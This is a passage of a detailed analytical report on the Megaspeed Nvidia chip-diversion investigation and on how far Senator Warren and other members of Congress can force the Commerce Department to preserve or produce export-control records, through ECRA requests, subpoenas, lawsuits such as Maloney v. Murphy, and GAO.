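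The government has not published the intelligence behind these reports. Beijing denies the allegation, and as of November 17 the Justice Department had not said whether it considered Alice Huang a Chinese agent, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Jensen Huang has publicly acknowledged a close personal relationship with her.

Accounts also differ on when President Trump learned of the relationship. Unnamed sources told reporters that officials briefed him in October 2025, two months before he let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The *New York Times* also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed him in May 2026 during a refueling stop in Alaska, when Rubio learned that Huang would join their trip to China. Asked on November 9 whether he had known at the time, Trump answered, "No, I didn't hear about it then." Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed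 export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports, includes both the allegations and his denial.

### Megaspeed's chips

Suspicions about Megaspeed had been public for more than a year. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee posted, Warren cited an October 9, 2025 *New York Times* article about the company's purchases. She also cited criminal cases over $160 million in Nvidia chips and $510 million in diverted servers. Warren therefore knew about Megaspeed when she wrote to Kessler in July, but she probably had no reason to mention it in a letter about foundries.

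The estimates measure different things. Warren and Coons put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at $4.8 billion, while Bloomberg found more than $4.6 billion of imports in trade records, according to a summary on the page carrying EconoTimes' *Warren, Coons Ask Trump Officials to Preserve Nvidia Export Records* (2026). Neither figure shows how many chips went on to China. The EconoTimes page also summarises a report by the South Korean broadcaster YTN that at least $7.5 billion of chips reached Chinese companies through a network linked to Alice Huang. If all three figures are right, that network must have included buyers other than Megaspeed.

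BIS was not enforcing a general licence requirement for Singapore at the time, so the purchases themselves would mainly be a problem if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or the sellers knew the chips would go to China. Warren and Coons asked for records on Megaspeed's "former parent entity", 7Road Holdings. Those records could help establish who owned Megaspeed.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Yam News.

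### The Commerce inquiry

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated November 17, gave the administration's own account. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

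The *New York Times* had given a less flattering account on November 9. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Commerce investigators were months into their work when it came to "a sudden halt". In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed BIS officials saying Kessler had permitted Nvidia to contact them about the case. Public Trust Tracker attributes this to an unnamed Commerce official. The investigators declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce officials also said that no senior official had told the investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

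Teter's emails came before the halt, but this does not show they caused it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. Agencies often stop their own inquiries when prosecutors ask, to avoid interfering with a criminal case. Still, the two departments issued their joint statement to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, and it mentions neither Teter's emails nor a pause. Singapore's government also said it asked for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", which fits poorly with the administration's description of a vigorous investigation.

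The joint statement announced no charges. On December 8, federal prosecutors in New York announced a superseding indictment, which replaces or adds to an earlier one, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), the indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Prosecutors still have to prove this. But the charges make it harder to argue that Commerce suppressed the case by handing it over, though the pause may have slowed it.

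### Huang's Senate testimony

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He told Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

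Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman and Feldman. Senators from both parties challenged him, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Both of his claims could be true, because someone can smuggle a server long after Nvidia has lawfully sold the chips inside it. His testimony did not settle whether Nvidia ignored warning signs about its customers.

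His admission lends little support to Warren's July argument because he was talking about computers that contain Nvidia's finished chips, not chips that foundries make for disguised Chinese buyers.

Warren, the committee's most senior Democrat, said in her opening statement that the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". Scott, the chairman, told Huang that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren had already asked the government to preserve records.

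### The Warren and Coons letter

Warren and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, sent their letter on November 11 to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, Rubio, and Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. The copy posted by the Senate Banking Committee shows that they asked the three officials to preserve, among other things:

- intelligence assessments of the suspected Chinese operation, including a memorandum that reportedly circulated before Trump's May 2026 visit to China;
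- legal and policy analyses of whether to warn Nvidia's leadership that it was a target;
- communications between Huang and Trump, and records of Huang's meetings with senior officials about export controls;
- Teter's August 2025 correspondence with Kessler, and a reported call between them about Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive;
- records on the transfer, suspension or termination of the Commerce investigation, including checks of chip inventories in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia; and
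- records of discussions about export controls before Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping, China's president.

The senators also asked Commerce to preserve all records on how the government administered and enforced export controls on advanced AI chips, expressly including licensing decisions. This covers most of what Warren had demanded in July, so Commerce now had a second letter about those records, whether or not it had already produced them.

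Warren and Coons cited the Federal Records Act, which governs how agencies keep and dispose of their records, and the Presidential Records Act, which does the same for the White House. Neither law gives a senator a right to see the records. The senators do not appear to have invoked the ECRA clause, which would not usually cover an intelligence memorandum or a note of a call between Trump and Huang.

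The senators wanted written confirmation by November 17 that the three offices had issued preservation instructions. They also asked for a briefing for members of Congress on the national security risks. There appears to be no public record of either the confirmation or the briefing. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, dated November 17, the two departments did not mention preserving records. The offices may have replied privately, or issued the instructions without telling the senators.

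### Other letters from Congress

On November 12, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the ranking Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, sent Lutnick their own preservation request. In the letter, which the Senate Finance Committee posted, they announced an investigation into the H200 sales and the 25% tariff. They asked Commerce to keep existing and future records on the trade investigation behind the tariff, on Nvidia's licence applications, and on its communications with or about Nvidia and Huang. They cited press reports that Commerce had approved sales to Chinese "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

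Senator Maria Cantwell, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick about export policy. In the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), dated November 16, she demanded that he use his powers under ECRA to stop advanced chips from reaching companies with ties to China. She accused his department of resisting efforts by Treasury, State and Defense to restrict Megaspeed, and of refusing to close the loophole for Chinese companies using chips in foreign data centres. The second accusation was soon out of date because BIS filed its rule on remote access the same day.

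Cantwell claims that suspending the investigation let Megaspeed continue to acquire chips. According to the government, however, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, before the reported suspension. Megaspeed could still have bought servers from other companies, but Cantwell would need evidence of such purchases after that date.

Besides asking Commerce to preserve records, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick for communications and other documents about Nvidia's contacts with the Megaspeed investigators, and for written responses by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). As the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Meeks could have invoked the ECRA clause, as he had in December 2025, but the article does not mention that he did.

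On November 18, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also asked Nvidia, Lutnick and Kessler for briefings, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

### What a preservation request requires

A preservation request is a request for officials to keep records in case they are needed for a later investigation. Unlike a demand to produce records, it does not involve handing them over or describing them.

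A letter from two senators in the minority does not by itself create a legal duty to preserve records. The Federal Records Act restricts when agencies can destroy records, but it lets them dispose of many on approved schedules. Warren and Coons were in effect asking the three offices to suspend that routine disposal for anything related to Nvidia or AI chip controls. If BIS deleted an old email on schedule, without meaning to hide it, it would go against their request but might not break any law.

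Deliberate destruction is much riskier. In a footnote, Wyden and Neal cited two criminal statutes. The first sets a maximum sentence of five years for destroying records to impede a congressional investigation. It may not fit their letter well, because it refers to inquiries by a chamber or a committee and they wrote as ranking members. The second sets a maximum of 20 years for destroying records to impede an actual or contemplated investigation within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It would protect records relevant to the Justice Department's Megaspeed case even if no member of Congress had written. The letters could still matter as evidence, because an official who received one could hardly claim not to know that the records were important.

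### One file, four kinds of letter

Suppose BIS has a file on Megaspeed that contains a server maker's application for a licence to supply the company, sales records that Nvidia gave to investigators, a report on the June 2025 inspection, and a draft memo on whether to pause the inquiry. The table below shows what each kind of letter would mean for this file.

| Letter | What Commerce would have to do with the file |
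|---|---|
| Preservation request, such as Warren and Coons's | Keep everything the records laws protect, but show it to no one |
| Ordinary request for documents, such as Kamlager-Dove and Meeks's | Nothing, though it could choose to hand over some or all of the file |
| Statutory request under the ECRA clause | Make at least the application and Nvidia's sales records available to the committee |
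| Demand for a change of policy, such as Cantwell's | Nothing, because the letter is not about records |

Under a statutory request, the committee's right to the inspection report would be less clear than its right to the application. BIS wrote the report, but much of it would be information that agents obtained from Megaspeed during an enforcement activity, so the committee would have a good claim to at least those facts. The draft memo would be the hardest to get, since it is internal advice and Commerce could claim executive privilege. Commerce might also try to delay the whole request because of the criminal case, although the clause contains no exception for open investigations.

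A real Megaspeed file might well contain no licence application, since BIS was not generally requiring one for Singapore. In that case, Nvidia's sales records would be the most useful documents the committee could clearly obtain.

Warren's July demand might not cover the Megaspeed records. She had asked for licence records on chips under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, and Commerce could say that servers sold to Megaspeed were a separate matter. A new statutory request naming Megaspeed would have avoided that argument, at least for the records Commerce held. But she could also send a preservation request to the State Department and the White House. It suited her because she expected to take over the committee in January and could then ask for the records with more power.

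## What can compel an answer

ECRA requires Commerce to make export information available to Congress, but it sets no penalty for refusing and no procedure for suing the department. Warren could have sued anyway, with doubtful prospects, or asked GAO to seek the records. She will have much better options if she becomes chair of the Banking Committee in January 2027, though even a subpoena is hard to enforce against an administration determined to resist.

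### Remedies in ECRA

The clause Warren invoked is in ECRA's enforcement section, but the powers in that section belong to Commerce. If a company ignores a subpoena from the Secretary, for example, a federal court can order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. The act gives Congress no equivalent power. Its penalties apply to people who violate export controls, and Commerce and the Justice Department decide when to seek them.

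ECRA also rules out the usual lawsuit. Someone who believes that a federal agency is unlawfully withholding something would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted functions under ECRA from that act's provisions for court review, with two exceptions, neither of which covers requests from Congress. Congress probably wanted only to keep exporters from litigating licence decisions, but the wording is broad enough to weaken its own rights as well.

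Commerce may already have missed another duty to Congress under the same act. ECRA requires an annual report from BIS, and Warren asked for the 2024 report in her July 29 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee posted. She cited the 2025 report in the same letter, so BIS had apparently issued it without giving Congress the earlier one.

### Letters, statutory requests and subpoenas

The table compares an ordinary oversight letter, such as Warren's from July 29, with a statutory request and with a committee subpoena, such as the one the Banking Committee authorized for Lutnick in December.

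| | Ordinary letter | Statutory request under ECRA | Committee subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | Any member of Congress | The chair or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction | The committee, or its chair alone if the committee's rules allow |
| What the recipient must do | Nothing, if the sender is not a chair | Make available information obtained under the export rules | Produce the records or testimony described, subject to any valid privilege |
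| Who can enforce it | No one | ECRA names no one, though a court might hear a suit | The full Senate, through contempt or, in limited cases, a lawsuit |

In its 2017 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that a request from a committee or its chair obliges the executive branch to try to accommodate Congress's needs, and that a subpoena and contempt proceedings can follow. In 2019 it added that agencies could decline requests from members who are not chairs if answering would be too burdensome, expose privileged or confidential information, or delay replies to committees.

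Rapallo (2026), in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority*, objects that no letter, whoever signs it, is enforceable until a committee issues a subpoena, and that any committee member can move for one. Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House Oversight Committee, cites Representative Summer Lee, who won a committee vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein over the chairman's opposition. The procedural point is fair, but it does not help a member who lacks the votes, and Warren would have needed Republican votes in July.

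Republicans turned to a subpoena after the Huang affair. On December 1, a Republican senator suggested subpoenaing Lutnick because he had backed out of testifying (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*). Two days later, the committee authorized a subpoena in case he misses the December 17 hearing (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). But the subpoena is meant to secure Lutnick's testimony, not the records Warren wanted.

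### Enforcing a subpoena against officials

A subpoena creates a clear legal duty, but the Senate has only weak means of enforcing it against the executive branch. It can hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to bring charges. The department has long said it will not prosecute an official for withholding information if the President has claimed executive privilege over it.

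The Senate's power to sue is also limited. A 1978 law lets it ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce a committee's subpoena, but the law generally excludes executive branch officials acting in their official capacity. It covers them only if they refuse for a personal reason, such as the right against self-incrimination, rather than a governmental one that the executive branch has authorized. If Kessler withheld BIS's internal assessments because the President had claimed privilege, the Senate could not use this law. It could try to sue under the general federal jurisdiction statute, but the administration would argue that Congress had deliberately kept such disputes out of court.

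The House is in a somewhat better position because the 1978 law, including its exclusion for officials, does not apply to it. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena to former White House counsel Don McGahn in a suit the full House had authorized. Standing is the personal stake a plaintiff must have before a federal court can hear a case. It is still unsettled whether the House also needs a statute that allows it to sue.

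### How Commerce has treated earlier requests

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked the first Trump administration's Commerce Department for licensing records in November 2020, when he was the ranking minority member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He and the administration were from the same party, so BIS's poor response had little to do with party. McCaul wanted quarterly reports on licence applications under several rules, including the applicant, the buyer's name in English and Chinese, the value and the decision. He also asked for is-informed letters and the results of site inspections.

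BIS claimed that the information McCaul requested was too difficult and time-consuming to compile, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*. Much of it appeared in a Reuters article in early 2021, while he was still waiting. McCaul accused BIS of failing to meet its statutory duty, although his original letter had not cited the ECRA clause. BIS's excuse had some merit, because the clause does not clearly require the agency to write a new report every quarter. The same excuse would be weaker against Warren's request, which was mostly for existing documents.

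The committee eventually got licence data, and in October 2021 it published figures on exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, both of which were on the Entity List. Reuters reported that between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. ECRA leaves such disclosures to the full committee, where Democrats then held the majority, so making the figures public took almost a year and required the other party's cooperation.

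Warren and Meeks seem to have had more success with their December 2025 request about Nvidia's H200 chips. On March 16, 2026, they said they had reviewed the recently issued BIS licence that was the first to let Nvidia export H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). They warned that the sales risked harming national security but gave no details because of disclosure restrictions.

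The ECRA clause is the most likely explanation for how they saw the licence, since it restricts disclosure in the same way. If so, Commerce has already accepted that a ranking minority member can use the clause and that it covers a document BIS wrote itself. The department would find it awkward to argue otherwise about the July demand. But Warren, who publicised her review of the H200 licence, has announced no similar review of the foundry records.

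On March 29 she and Meeks used the clause again to request information on exports of semi-automatic firearms. Their letter (Sen. Warren's office, 2026) asked for the number of licences, the conditions BIS had attached, the destination countries and any checks on whether the guns had reached the black market, all by April 13. The July demand was therefore at least her third use of the clause in seven months. She was treating it as a routine oversight tool, which is sensible if Commerce answers some of the requests.

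### *Maloney v. Murphy*

No court appears to have decided whether a ranking minority member can enforce the ECRA clause. The closest case is about a 1928 law that entitles any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, to information from federal agencies. Agencies have honoured some requests under this law. In 2016, for example, the State Department gave House Democrats records about Colin Powell's advice to Hillary Clinton on email (Rapallo 2026, *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*).

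The dispute in *Maloney* began with the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, leasing the Old Post Office building in Washington to a company owned by Donald Trump and his children. The lease barred elected officials from benefiting from it. After Trump won the 2016 election, GSA gave Democrats on the committee some of the lease records under the 1928 law. After he took office, GSA refused to give them more in a one-page letter that did not mention the law, and the members sued.

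A district court dismissed the case for lack of standing, but the D.C. Circuit reversed 2–1 in December 2020. In *Maloney v. Murphy*, Judge Millett (2020) compared the members to people who request records under FOIA. An agency injures those people when it withholds information that a statute entitles them to, and she saw no reason to treat a right that belongs only to legislators differently. GSA had injured the members who asked, rather than the House as a whole.

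Millett distinguished the case from *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court turned away a challenge by six members of Congress to a law they had voted against. They argued that the law weakened Congress, a harm that every member shared. She also rejected the government's argument that the minority should seek a subpoena instead. The majority could already issue subpoenas, so a right that depended on its consent would be worthless.

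Judge Douglas Ginsburg dissented. The members wanted the records to oversee the executive branch and propose legislation, which he considered powers of the House, not personal rights. He therefore concluded that any injury was to the House, which could issue a subpoena and authorize a lawsuit if a majority wished. He warned that the ruling would let a small group, even an "ideological fringe" of the minority party, harass agencies. Millett replied that members had been able to request similar records under FOIA since 1966 without that effect.

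Millett has the better argument about FOIA. The government conceded that the same members could have sued under that law, and it is hard to see why a right that Congress gave specifically to them should be less enforceable. But Ginsburg's view fits the Supreme Court's general wariness of lawsuits by legislators, and a majority of the current justices might well agree with him.

The executive branch opposed the ruling under both parties. The U.S. government's *Maloney v. Murphy* (2021), filed under President Biden, asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. When that failed, the Justice Department's *Carnahan v. Maloney* (2022) asked the Supreme Court to take it. The Court agreed in May 2023, but according to Rapallo, the Biden administration had by then produced most of the records its predecessor had withheld, and the members dropped their suit in June.

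The Supreme Court then vacated the D.C. Circuit's judgment without ruling on standing, according to the docket in *No. 22-425*. Millett's opinion is no longer binding as a result, although another court could still find it persuasive. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have dismissed the government's appeal instead, which would have left the judgment in place.

Earlier decisions are divided. In 2002 a district court ruled for House members who wanted adjusted census data from Commerce, but in 2006 another found that members had no standing to seek cost estimates for a law on drug prices. In a law review article, Mank calls the *Maloney* ruling questionable because it conflicts with two district court decisions. Feinstein's *Agencies’ Responsibilities to Inform Congress* cites a 1994 case in which a judge dismissed a ranking member's suit because the member had not persuaded his colleagues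 to authorize his request. But the judge noted that small groups of House members had other ways to request information without waiting for the committee to act.

Members still use the 1928 law. In July 2025, Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee used it to request the Justice Department's records on Epstein. In 2023, Republicans changed the House rules so that the House committee's chair must be one of the seven members who sign a request. Rapallo doubts that one chamber can narrow a statutory right this way.

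### Whether Warren could sue

Warren would have an advantage over the plaintiffs in *Maloney* because her injury looks more personal. ECRA gives the right to request information to the ranking minority member by title, so she did not need other members to join her.

But the clause requires Commerce to make the information available "to a committee or subcommittee", not to the member who asks. Commerce could argue that any refusal injured the committee and that Warren cannot sue on its behalf without its approval. The argument is serious and would have been harder to make in *Maloney*, because the 1928 law does not specify who receives the information.

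Even if Warren had standing, she would need a legal basis for her suit. The D.C. Circuit left open whether the 1928 law gave members a right to sue, whether a court should decline to intervene in a dispute between the branches, and whether the law covered the records. All three questions would arise under ECRA, and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would make the first particularly difficult for Warren.

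Warren could ask for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a legal duty. Courts grant one only when the duty is clear. A demand for the foundries' quarterly reports might meet that standard, but a demand for BIS's drafts almost certainly would not.

The best reason not to sue is the time a lawsuit would take. The GSA dispute lasted seven years and four Congresses, according to Rapallo, and ended only after a different administration produced the records. Warren had less than six months between her July letter and the start of a new Congress in which she expected to be chair.

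### Asking GAO for help

GAO offers the minority a clearer route to court, at least on paper. It gives requests from ranking minority members the same priority as requests from chairs. If an agency withholds records, GAO can demand them in writing, wait 20 days for a response, report the refusal to Congress and the President, and then sue. ECRA lets GAO share confidential export information with Congress.

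GAO rarely sues for records. In 2002 a district court dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law, with no Senate votes against it, confirming that GAO can sue without further approval. Rapallo writes that GAO has not needed this power since, although it seems to help in negotiations. The President or the White House budget director can block a suit over some internal and law-enforcement records. This might protect BIS's drafts, but probably not the foundries' reports.

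Warren had already used GAO to challenge Commerce's non-enforcement policy. Asking it to audit the foundry licences would have been a natural next step and much safer than suing in her own name.

### If Warren becomes chair

Raw Story's *Senators fire opening shot at Trump aides over Nvidia CEO’s suspected spy* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Warren as the incoming chair of the Banking Committee. As chair, she could repeat her July demand under the same clause. Her statutory right would be no broader, but Commerce would have to negotiate with her under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. She would also control the committee's agenda, so she could call Kessler to a hearing and ask him under oath what BIS had told TSMC about licences.

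Access to subpoenas would be the greatest change. Senate rules let each committee decide how to issue them. Some committees let the chair act alone, but none lets other members do so. The Banking Committee will publish its rules for the new Congress in early 2027, which will determine whether Warren needs a vote to issue one. If she does, she will need her party's members to vote together.

A subpoena could cover everything in her July letter, including records BIS wrote itself, because a subpoena does not depend on whether BIS "obtained" the information. Commerce could still claim executive privilege over the drafts and internal assessments, and the Senate would then face the same obstacles to prosecution and a lawsuit.

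Warren could avoid much of this by sending subpoenas to companies instead. Any chip company that received an is-informed letter or an advisory opinion from BIS should have a copy. Foundries should have the customer-screening forms, including any they never sent to the government. A private company cannot claim executive privilege for itself, and the 1978 law lets the Senate sue one that refuses to comply. A foreign foundry might argue that a Senate subpoena does not cover records held abroad, but TSMC has operations in the United States and good reason to stay on friendly terms with Congress.

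A Democratic majority on the committee could also vote to publish a foundry's confidential reports. In July, Warren would have needed Republican votes to publish them.

She might also work with Meeks, who is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, because the House has a better chance than the Senate of getting a court to enforce a subpoena against Commerce.
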